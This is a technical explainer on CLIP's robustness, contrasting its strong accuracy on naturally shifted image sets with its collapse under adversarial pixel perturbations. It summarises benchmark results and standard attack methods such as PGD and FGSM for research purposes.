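# Why CLIP resists natural distribution shift but fails under adversarial perturbation

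## CLIP and the two kinds of test it is given

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a neural network that matches images with text. OpenAI released it in 2021, and researchers use it mainly as an image classifier. Its robustness, meaning how well its accuracy holds up on images unlike the ordinary photographs of a standard test, is unusually high under natural distribution shift but very low under adversarial perturbation. A natural distribution shift is a change in the kind of image, such as from photographs to sketches, with no deliberate alteration of the pixels. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen by an optimisation procedure to make a model misclassify it.

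CLIP has a good chance of correctly labelling a black-and-white sketch of a magpie with hardly any feather texture. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and found it much more accurate on sketches, artwork and other unfamiliar pictures than earlier classifiers that did equally well on ordinary photographs. But if an adversarial perturbation changes each pixel value in a colour photograph of the same bird by at most 4 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, CLIP will almost certainly mislabel it, even though the photograph looks the same to a person. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, tested a version of CLIP against perturbations of this size on STL-10, a test set of ten everyday classes, including birds. It labelled 96.40% of the original images correctly and 0.16% of the perturbed ones.

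According to *Beyond False Stability* (2026), CLIP's vulnerability to adversarial perturbation remains hard to fix, and it matters beyond classification because developers also use CLIP for retrieval, object detection and segmentation.

### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns text into an embedding of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained eight versions, which differ in the image encoder. Five use a ResNet, an established convolutional design, and three use a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. In names such as ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, the letter after the hyphen indicates the network's size and the number is the patch width in pixels. Su and Balogh attacked ViT-B/32.

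Most image classifiers before CLIP learned from ImageNet, about 1.28 million training photographs that human workers had sorted into 1,000 classes. Such a model can only answer with one of those 1,000 labels. For CLIP, OpenAI gathered 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. The team searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and article titles from Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query so that popular subjects would not dominate.

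The team first trained a network to predict an image's caption word by word. It learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted which words occur in the caption, in any order. The team then tried contrastive learning, which gives CLIP the first word of its name. The network only has to work out which caption belongs to which image, and this easier task made learning another four times more efficient.

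Training proceeds in batches of N pairs, with N = 32,768. Every image in the batch could in principle go with every caption, which gives N × N possible pairings, a little over a billion. Only N of them are real. CLIP scores each pairing by the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, f for the image and t for the text:

cos(f, t) = (f · t) / (‖f‖ ‖t‖)

The numerator is the dot product of the two embeddings, and the denominator divides out their lengths, so the score depends only on how closely their directions match. It runs from −1 to 1. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N real pairs and lower that of the N² − N wrong ones. In effect, the model has to pick the right caption for each image from 32,768 options, and the right image for each caption from as many. The training loss is the average of the losses on these two tasks. The team trained both encoders from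 scratch and altered the training images only by cropping a random square from each.

### Classifying images without labelled training

Zero-shot classification means assigning an image to the class whose description has the text embedding closest to the image embedding, with no labelled training for the task. To classify the magpie, a user writes a short description for each candidate class, passes them all through the text encoder, passes the picture through the image encoder, and picks the description with the highest cosine similarity. CLIP can also turn the similarities into probabilities. For an image embedding f and class embeddings t₁ to tₖ, the probability of class i is

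pᵢ = exp(cos(f, tᵢ) / T) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f, tⱼ) / T)

where T, the temperature, is typically 0.01. Dividing by so small a number stretches small differences. If only two classes are on offer and their similarities to the image are 0.28 and 0.25, the probabilities come out at roughly 95% and 5%. The temperature never changes which class wins. It does change how confident the answer looks, and that confidence is the quantity an attacker works on.

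The wording of the text descriptions, called prompts, affects CLIP's accuracy. A class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one "crane" class for the machine and another for the bird. CLIP's training images were also rarely paired with a single word. Radford and colleagues therefore put each name into the template "A photo of a {label}.", which raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the name alone. Averaging the text embeddings from 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. For satellite images, they used "a satellite photo of a {label}."

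The text encoder can also be seen as generating classifiers. The class embeddings act as the weights of a linear classifier on top of the image encoder, so a new list of class names produces a new classifier without further training. Calling this "zero-shot" is slightly generous. Radford and colleagues use the term for datasets that CLIP was not trained to label, even if its web training data included thousands of captioned images of the same classes, such as magpies.

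### Five test sets of unfamiliar images

To measure natural distribution shift, researchers collect new images of ImageNet's classes and compare a model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on ImageNet's own test images. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) used five such sets and scored models by effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new images beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

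ImageNet-V2 changes the least. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure that had produced the original test images as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for pictures from a similar period and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to select the ones that showed the right object. From these they drew three versions of the test set, each with 10,000 photographs, ten per class. The versions differ in how consistently the workers had picked the images. In the version closest to ImageNet, an average of 73% of workers selected each picture, against 71% for the original test images; in the easiest version the figure was 93%. The source, the classes and the style of photography stay the same, so the shift comes from which pictures passed human selection.

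ImageNet-R, where the R stands for renditions, tests models on artworks and other depictions of objects instead of ordinary photographs of them. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) gathered 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes with search terms such as "origami", "embroidery", "tattoo" and "plush object". These pictures mostly preserve an object's shape but not its texture or material. The researchers chose the 200 classes so that confusing two of them would be a serious mistake, since few people can tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. A fair comparison uses a model's ordinary ImageNet accuracy on the same 200 classes.

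*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 black-and-white images, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its makers searched Google Images for "sketch of" and the class name, then deleted irrelevant results by hand. Where fewer than 50 images remained, they added flipped or rotated copies. ImageNet-R also contains line drawings, and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) treats ImageNet-Sketch as a subset of it in content, so the two are not fully independent tests of a model.

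*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) consists of photographs with randomised backgrounds, object rotations and camera viewpoints. In ordinary photographs a chair usually stands upright on a floor, and a classifier can use the floor as a clue. In ObjectNet the chair may lie on its side somewhere chairs are not usually found. The idea came from controlled experiments in science, which remove incidental clues that would let a subject get the answer without doing the task.

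ImageNet-A has the most confusing name of the five, since the A stands for "adversarial" although nobody altered the images. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded real photographs of 200 ImageNet classes and removed every one that a pair of ResNet-50 classifiers could recognise, along with any image to which either classifier gave more than 15% confidence in the correct class. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after this filtering and 80 after the rest of the selection. The full set has 7,500 images, and the team estimated that people label about 90% of them correctly. The shift is towards images that are difficult for one older family of models. The team selected the images once, against ResNet-50, and the set has stayed the same for every model since.

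### How an attack on CLIP works

For an adversarial test, the experimenter starts from an ordinary photograph, here the magpie, and searches for a perturbation δ to add to it. A digital photograph stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any of these numbers may change, as a fraction of 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows each to rise or fall by up to 4. In symbols, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest single change in δ. The limit applies to each number separately, so all 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 image may change at once.

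Budgets vary between papers, and a score means little unless the budget is given. Su and Balogh use 4/255. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) uses 1/255 for its main comparisons. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* goes down to 0.5/255 because models without special training fail so easily at anything larger. That is half of one brightness level, a smaller change than an ordinary image file can store.

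The attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the model's loss the most. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) defines the loss for zero-shot CLIP as the cross-entropy over the class scores, which is −log p for the correct class, with p from the temperature formula above. The loss is near zero when CLIP is confident and right, and it grows as the probability of "magpie" falls. The attack changes only the image, moving its embedding away from the magpie description and towards whichever other class descriptions are easiest to reach. Any wrong answer counts as a success. In the usual "white-box" setting, the attacker has the model's weights and knows the correct label.

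No formula gives the best perturbation directly, so attackers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from the original photograph, often with a little random noise inside the budget.
2. Run CLIP on the image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
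4. Push any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Return to step 2 and repeat.

Su and Balogh ran ten rounds with a step of 1/255. Four steps can move a pixel value from the original to the edge of a 4/255 budget, and the remaining rounds let it change direction as the other pixels change.

A run of PGD can get stuck and miss a perturbation that exists. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack found within the budget, so a weak attack can only overstate it. AutoAttack is a stricter test because it runs several different attacks on each image and counts the image as correctly classified only if all of them fail. *Robust CLIP* (2024) evaluates CLIP with the first two attacks in AutoAttack, both refinements of PGD. One raises the cross-entropy and the other raises a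 loss based on the gaps between class scores. Each takes 100 steps, compared with the ten that Su and Balogh used.

### Where common corruptions fall

Common corruptions are alterations, such as noise and blur, that a tester applies to images without regard to the model. The usual benchmark, ImageNet-C, degrades ImageNet's test photographs with fifteen types of corruption at five levels of severity. The types are grouped as noise, blur, weather effects such as artificial snow, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists nineteen types, so two published averages on "ImageNet-C" may cover different corruptions.

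Corruptions and adversarial perturbations both alter the pixels of an existing photograph, so Fang and colleagues group them as "synthetic" shifts rather than natural ones. In other respects, corruptions are more like sketches. They are usually easy to see, and they come from a fixed recipe, so every model gets the same degraded images, whereas an adversarial attack creates new images for each model. The difference is large in practice. Recht and colleagues point out that adversarial perturbations must be carefully tuned, because models withstand random changes far better.

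Researchers disagree about how well a model's score on artificially corrupted images predicts its performance under natural shift. Radford and colleagues, following earlier work on ImageNet models, treat the two separately because techniques that help on altered images often bring no consistent gain on new ones. In the paper that introduced ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues tested this directly for blur. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr and found that performance on artificial blur tracked performance on real blur. But blur is a favourable case, since cameras often produce it. They also tested photographs of shopfronts from a country outside the training data. Error rates roughly doubled, and none of the ways they tried of altering the training images helped much.

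## Average performance on new images and worst-case performance on altered ones

Researchers report both kinds of robustness as the percentage of images classified correctly, but the two percentages measure different things. A test of natural distribution shift shows the model each new photo or artwork once, unaltered. An adversarial test searches through slightly altered versions of each image and counts the image as correct only if the model labels every version correctly. A model can therefore do well on the new images and score zero on the altered ones.

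### Effective robustness

Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of a model f on ImageNet's ordinary test images and acc₂(f) its accuracy on a shifted set such as ImageNet-R. Ranking models by acc₂ alone is misleading, because models that are better on ordinary photographs are usually better on unfamiliar ones too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) gives the example of one model that scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points from ordinary to shifted images, while the first model's drops by 5.

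To separate the two effects, they compare each model with what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here ρ is the effective robustness and β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is x. To fit β, Taori and colleagues took 78 models trained only on ImageNet's standard training set, with no technique meant to improve robustness. They measured both accuracies for each model and fitted a straight line after converting the accuracies to logits:

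logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit scale stretches differences between accuracies near 0% and 100%. An increase of one unit takes a model from 50% to 73% accuracy, but from 95% only to 98%. On this scale, the line fitted the ImageNet-V2 results almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding) and the ObjectNet results nearly as well (r² = 0.95).

The method depends on shifted accuracy rising very regularly with ordinary accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how general this pattern is on more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. R² was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. When a network's settings were changed, its training was stopped early or it was trained on as little as 1% of the data, its two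 accuracies stayed on the same line. Existing theory did not predict this regularity. It only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, using a measure of the distance between the two kinds of image, so it would allow two equally accurate models to differ widely on the new images.

Miller and colleagues tested models on tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no question, to 95% on these samples, so there is no usable baseline β for predicting one accuracy from the other. For wildlife photographs, models pre-trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so the baseline also depends on which models are used to fit it. A positive ρ for CLIP therefore means that it lies above the line for ImageNet-trained models, but does not show why.

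### An example with two ResNet-50s

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, compared CLIP's models with ImageNet-trained models of the same design. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 76.13% on ImageNet and 35.05% on ImageNet-R. CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 59.85% and 60.51%. (ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, so the slightly higher score there does not mean that CLIP finds artwork easier than photographs.)

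These four numbers give a lower bound on CLIP's effective robustness without fitting a line. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 is a standard model, so β(76.13%) should be about 35%. Since β rises with ordinary accuracy, β(59.85%) can't be more than that. CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-R is then at least

60.51 − 35.05 ≈ 25 points.

The real figure should be higher, because a standard model with only 59.85% on ImageNet would probably do worse than 35% on artwork.

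The bound is approximate because an individual ResNet-50 need not lie exactly on the line, and because Taori and colleagues fit the ImageNet-R line to accuracy on its 200 classes, while 76.13% and 59.85% are accuracies on all 1,000. The argument requires only that CLIP's model also be the less accurate of the two on those 200 classes, which is likely given the 16-point gap. CLIP's lead is large but had a precedent, since the highest effective robustness that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNet-R was 29.1 points, for a model trained on far more images than ImageNet contains.

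### Robust accuracy

For n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, the robust accuracy of f at budget ε is

RA(f, ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The bracket is 1 if the model labels the altered image correctly and 0 if it does not. The formula takes the minimum separately for each image, so a single misclassified version brings that image's score to 0, even if the model labels every other version correctly. At a budget of 4/255, each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 image can take nine whole-number values (fewer if it is already close to black or white), so the number of permitted versions of one photograph can have more than 140,000 digits.

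Effective robustness puts no limit on this quantity. Suppose that a model decides between two classes by the sign of a score s(x). Suppose also that there is some direction u in pixel space along which all natural images, photographs and sketches alike, have the same value c. Now build a second model with the score

s′(x) = s(x) + K(u · x − c)

The added term is zero on every natural image, so the two models give the same labels and have identical acc₁, acc₂ and ρ. But an attacker who changes each pixel value by ε, with the same sign as the matching entry of u, adds an extra Kε‖u‖₁ to the score, where ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of u's entries. K can be arbitrarily large, so the second model's robust accuracy can be zero at any budget, however small.

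Real images vary at least slightly along every direction, but the idea has experimental support. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used a controlled visual task that let them restrict attacks to images the task could produce. This removed 90% of the adversarial errors. Most of the perturbations that had fooled the network led to images the task would never have generated, so no test of ordinary accuracy would have caught the mistakes.

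### Why worst-case changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained adversarial perturbations with the simplest possible classifier. Its score is s(x) = w · x, with one weight for each pixel value, and the sign of the score decides the class. A perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ. An attacker who wants to lower the score sets each δᵢ to −ε if the weight wᵢ is positive and to +ε if it is negative. Each pixel value then lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, and the total change is

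ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

If a coin flip chooses the sign of each δᵢ instead, the pushes mostly cancel. The average change is zero. Each pixel value contributes a variance of ε²wᵢ², so the standard deviation of the total is

ε √(Σᵢ wᵢ²) = ε‖w‖₂

Both perturbations change every pixel value by ε and would look equally faint to a person, but their effects differ by a factor of ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂. If the n weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so ‖w‖₁ is about 0.80n and ‖w‖₂ is about √n. The ratio is then about 0.80√n, or about 310 for n = 150,528. Rescaling the weights does not change this ratio.

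Suppose an image's score is ten standard deviations from zero, where the standard deviation measures how much the score varies under random noise of size 4/255. Roughly one random pattern in 10²³ would change the image's label. The attacker's pattern moves the score by 310 standard deviations, so changing the label takes only about a thirtieth of the 4/255 budget, or an eighth of one brightness level.

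The smallest budget that brings the score to zero is |w · x| / ‖w‖₁. High dimension lets a model withstand nearly all random noise while remaining very easy to attack, but it doesn't by itself make this budget small, since a model with large enough scores would be safe. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 input dimensions, in which a linear classifier tolerated random noise at least 15 times as long as the shortest successful perturbation. As the dimension grew, the tolerance for random noise rose and the shortest successful perturbation stayed the same length. For linear classifiers, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds the condition that the image must lie further from the true boundary between the classes than from the model's boundary. Otherwise the perturbation has changed what the picture shows, and the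 new label is right.

### What carries over to deep networks

CLIP's scores are not linear in the pixels. But for two candidate descriptions t₁ and t₂, the choice between them depends on the gap

g(x) = cos(f(x), t₁) − cos(f(x), t₂)

where f(x) is the image embedding. For a small enough δ, the gap changes by about ∇g · δ, where ∇g is the gradient of g with respect to the pixels. The gradient takes the place of w, and the largest change is about ε‖∇g‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of size ε in the sign of the loss gradient. It raised the error rate of a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 89.4%, though with a large budget of a quarter of the full pixel range. Projected gradient descent is a repeated version of the same step.

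The figure of 310 assumes normally distributed weights. A real gradient could give any ratio from 1, if only one pixel value matters, to 388, if all matter equally. The straight-line approximation is also doubtful except very close to the image. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method that divides the straight path between two inputs into segments on which a network is exactly linear. They applied it to several networks and rejected the linearity assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation.

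A weaker version still holds if the boundary between two classes is fairly flat, even when the network's output rises and falls unevenly on the way to it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that random noise must then be about √d times longer than the shortest adversarial perturbation to change the label, where d is the number of input dimensions. For ImageNet networks √d is about 400. If an attacker can search only a random subspace with m dimensions, the factor is √(d/m), so an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times longer than the shortest one. On two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, the measured lengths were on average within 4% of this prediction.

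Small perturbations may be able to fool a network that has never been trained. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a step along the gradient fools fully connected networks with random weights, with probability approaching one as the input dimension grows. The proof doesn't cover CLIP's encoders, which have trained weights and a different architecture, but it weakens the idea that a network must learn something false from its training images before small perturbations can fool it.

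### Borderline cases

CLIP's score on ImageNet-A is an ordinary average over unaltered photographs, despite the set's name. But the set's makers chose photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, and this affects the baseline. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet brought at least eight on ImageNet-A, so they had to fit the baseline β as two lines that meet at the ResNet-50. In the 2024 comparison by Wang and colleagues, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 0.81% and CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 22.75%, so CLIP's effective robustness is about 22 points. If someone chose photographs that CLIP itself got wrong, CLIP would score near zero on them, even though they were unaltered.

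Selecting the worst case from a set of natural images can also produce something close to an adversarial test. Taori and colleagues used two collections of video clips in which a model's score depends on its worst result among about twenty neighbouring frames that look almost the same to a person. Among models that used extra data or a robustness technique, effective robustness against pixel attacks correlated with effective robustness on the video collections, at 0.84 for one and 0.70 for the other. With ImageNet-V2, where each image counts once, the correlation was about zero. Looking for the worst case seems to matter more here than whether the images are natural.

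Random noise is one of the common corruptions. Trying many noise patterns and keeping the worst one barely increases the damage. In the linear example, the most damaging of a million random patterns would move the score by about five standard deviations, while the computed perturbation would move it by 310.

A universal perturbation is a single δ that an attacker adds to every image. It resembles a corruption because every image gets the same treatment, but it is adversarial because the attacker computes it from the model. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated a simple version on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, which had a 1.6% error rate. They added one pattern, the signs of the classifier's weights, to one digit and subtracted it from the other, which raised the error rate to 99%. The attack is harder with many classes because one pattern can't usually line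 up with every class's weights. Accuracy under a universal perturbation is never lower than robust accuracy at the same budget, since an attacker who adapts δ to each image can always reuse the universal one.

### Do adversarial examples follow from errors in noise?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue against treating average and worst-case robustness as separate subjects. Their argument starts from Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel value a random amount with standard deviation σ. If a linear model mislabels a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is exactly

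d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. For the small images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class test set with 3,072 numbers per image, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer. Carried over to a 224 × 224 image and the normally distributed weights used above, the same 1% error rate, in noise of about 25 brightness levels, implies a successful attack with a budget of about a fifth of one level.

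Ford and colleagues then tested deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time and used projected gradient descent to find a nearby error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what a linear model would predict. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect for networks that still make mistakes in noise, and that no strange property of the decision boundary is needed to explain them.

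They also have a result that holds for any classifier, linear or not. If a model mislabels a fraction μ of noisy images, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This bound applies only to images that already contain noise. For clean images, they observed the link between errors in noise and distance to the nearest error only in the networks they tested, and an adversarially trained MNIST model was an exception because it resisted small perturbations but did no better in noise.

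Kindermans and Staats offer a partial objection, that adversarial errors are not just ordinary mistakes on hard images. On their task, ordinary test errors lay near the true boundary between classes, on images that are also harder for people, whereas adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. But Ford and colleagues' claim is about errors in noise, and there the two studies agree fairly well. When Kindermans and Staats trained their network with Gaussian noise, adversarial errors fell about as much as when they restricted the attack.

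The argument does not extend to natural distribution shift. It works because Gaussian noise spreads out in every direction around one image, so the error rate measures how much of the surrounding space the model gets wrong. A sketch of a magpie is not a noisy copy of a photograph, so CLIP's accuracy on sketches does not measure its errors in the space around the photograph. A model could label every sketch correctly and still mislabel 1% of the photograph's noisy copies, which is enough for the argument to apply.

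Even among corruptions, the link is inconsistent. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model did better than the ordinary model in noise but worse in fog and low contrast. Miller and colleagues found that Gaussian noise is one of the shifts for which ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy poorly. Taori and colleagues found that models' effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with their robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with their robustness to pixel attacks.

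## What the same CLIP models score on both tests

In 2021, CLIP's developers tested it on seven natural distribution shifts: the five image sets described earlier and two collections of video frames. They reported that CLIP closed up to 75% of the robustness gap, which is the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy on the shifted images. Their clearest comparison is between CLIP's best model, a ViT-L/14 that takes 336 × 336 pixel images, and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101. Both label 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly. On ImageNet-Sketch, the ResNet scores 25.2% and CLIP scores 60.2%, so the gap is 51 points for the ResNet and 16 for CLIP, or about 69% smaller. CLIP's lead is largest on ImageNet-A (77.1% against 2.7%) and smallest on ImageNet-V2 (70.1% against 64.3%), the set most like ImageNet.

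None of these seven sets contains altered images. In January 2021, a week after OpenAI announced CLIP, Stanislav Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* described an attack on the model using CIFAR-10, where it labelled 87.37% of the unaltered images correctly. The attack picks a particular wrong class and changes the image along the gradient until CLIP gives that class a high probability, typically more than 90% within 100 steps. The post shows that such perturbations are easy to find, but it doesn't establish CLIP's robust accuracy because it gives no perturbation budget and no success rate for the whole test set.

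Fort then changed the class descriptions without changing the images. A picture of an airplane that he had perturbed towards "frog" also matched "toad" when he gave CLIP a new list of names. A picture perturbed towards "deer" matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", although perturbations carried over to such roundabout descriptions much less often. So the attack doesn't depend on one word, and rewording the prompts is a poor defence. In a follow-up post, *Pixels still beat text*, Fort put a sticker reading "BIRD" on a picture of a dog, which made CLIP label it a bird, and then used a pixel perturbation to change the label to "frog".

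### The RoZ benchmark

Wang and colleagues combined both kinds of test in RoZ ("Robustness on Zero-shot"), a 2024 benchmark with the same seven natural shifts, three sets of synthetically altered photographs and eleven attacks. They ran it on six of CLIP's image encoders from 2021. Four of these (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16) have an ImageNet-trained counterpart of the same design.

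In all four pairs, CLIP is less accurate than its counterpart on ImageNet, by 14 to 17 points, and on ImageNet-V2, but more accurate on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP beats the standard models on every natural shift except ImageNet-V2, but their figures support this only for the ResNets. CLIP's ViT-B/32 scores lower than its counterpart on five of the seven sets, though only by 0.16 points on ObjectNet. Its effective robustness is probably still positive on most of them, because a model with 63.40% on ImageNet would normally do much worse than one with 78.73%. But of these two models, the ImageNet-trained one is the better choice for most of the natural shifts.

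The ImageNet-trained models win more consistently on the altered photographs. Across the four pairs of models and ImageNet-C's fifteen types of corruption, CLIP wins one of 60 comparisons (ViT-B/32 on artificial snow). Averaged over all corruptions, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scores 39.17% and CLIP's scores 26.67%. For ViT-B/16, the scores are 60.12% and 43.87%. Much of this deficit comes from CLIP's lower accuracy on clean images. Under corruption, CLIP's ResNet-50 keeps about 45% of its clean accuracy and its counterpart keeps 51%, while both versions of ViT-B/32 keep about 64%. Relative to clean accuracy, CLIP therefore does about as well as the standard models on common corruptions or slightly worse, without the large advantage it has on sketches.

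Stylized ImageNet consists of photographs that a computer has repainted in the style of paintings, which mostly preserves shapes but replaces textures. CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 12.71% on it, against 20.24% for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, and CLIP's ViT-B/16 scores 25.76% against 36.36%. CLIP does well on the real paintings in ImageNet-R, however. Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP does worse on synthetic shifts because its training data contained no such images.

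The third altered set, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by rotating. Its main score, the mean flip rate, measures how often the model's label changes within a sequence, scaled so that an older network, AlexNet, scores 100. CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 113.69 and its counterpart 57.90. For ViT-B/16, the scores are 64.85 and 33.15. In all four pairs, CLIP's label changes about twice as often. The flip rate doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct, so CLIP's lower accuracy can't directly explain the difference. It might do so indirectly, since a model with low confidence in its label is more likely to switch to another.

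The eleven attacks include one that writes a wrong class name on the image. The other ten change pixel values by up to 8/255, and Wang and colleagues ran them on CIFAR-10 and on 1,000 random ImageNet test images. They differ in what the attacker knows:

- In the four white-box attacks, the attacker has the model's weights. One is the single-step fast gradient sign method. Another, the basic iterative method (BIM), repeats that step twelve times and is very similar to projected gradient descent.
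- In the four transfer attacks, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model, a ResNet-152, and hopes that it also fools the target.
- In the two query attacks, NES and SPSA, the attacker sees only the target's output probabilities and estimates the gradient by trying random changes.

The table gives accuracies in percent for the smallest and largest of the four matched designs. Wang and colleagues report two ImageNet accuracies for CLIP's ViT-B/16, 66.94% with the natural shift results and 68.43% with the corruption results. The table uses the lower figure.

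| Test | ResNet-50, ImageNet-trained | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-trained | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 76.13 | 59.85 | 84.20 | 66.94 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.05 | 60.51 | 50.89 | 77.82 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.20 | 35.46 | 38.10 | 48.47 |
| White-box attack (BIM, 8/255) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Query attack (NES, 8/255) | 57.90 | 30.50 | 75.50 | 42.80 |
| Transfer attack (BIM, 8/255) | 56.20 | 54.30 | 80.20 | 64.60 |

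Better prompts didn't change these results much. Wang and colleagues also tested CLIP with prompts found by an automatic search on ImageNet's training images. This version scored within a few points of ordinary CLIP under the query attacks and less than a point above zero under the iterative white-box attacks. They conclude that the image encoder matters much more than the prompts.

### Is CLIP easier to fool than other undefended models?

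An undefended model is one that nobody has trained or modified to resist attacks. Wang and colleagues claim that undefended CLIP is more breakable than other undefended models, not just equally breakable. They report that CLIP scored 11.8% lower on average than the standard models on synthetic shifts and attacks.

The white-box results strongly support the claim that CLIP is as breakable as ImageNet-trained models. BIM reduced all six CLIP models to 0% accuracy, while the best ImageNet-trained model, ViT-B/32, kept 2.10%. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 kept 0.10%, or one correct image out of 1,000.

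The same results reveal little about whether CLIP is easier to break, because accuracy can't fall below zero. The single-step attack is weak enough to leave both models some accuracy to compare, but the gaps between the ResNets are too small to interpret. CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 5.90% against its counterpart's 8.30%, and CLIP's ResNet-101 scored 8.60% against 8.40%. Sampling error on 1,000 images is nearly 2 points either way at these accuracies. The ImageNet-trained ViTs did hold up better than CLIP's, scoring 22.00% against 10.20% for ViT-B/32 and 16.10% against 6.70% for ViT-B/16.

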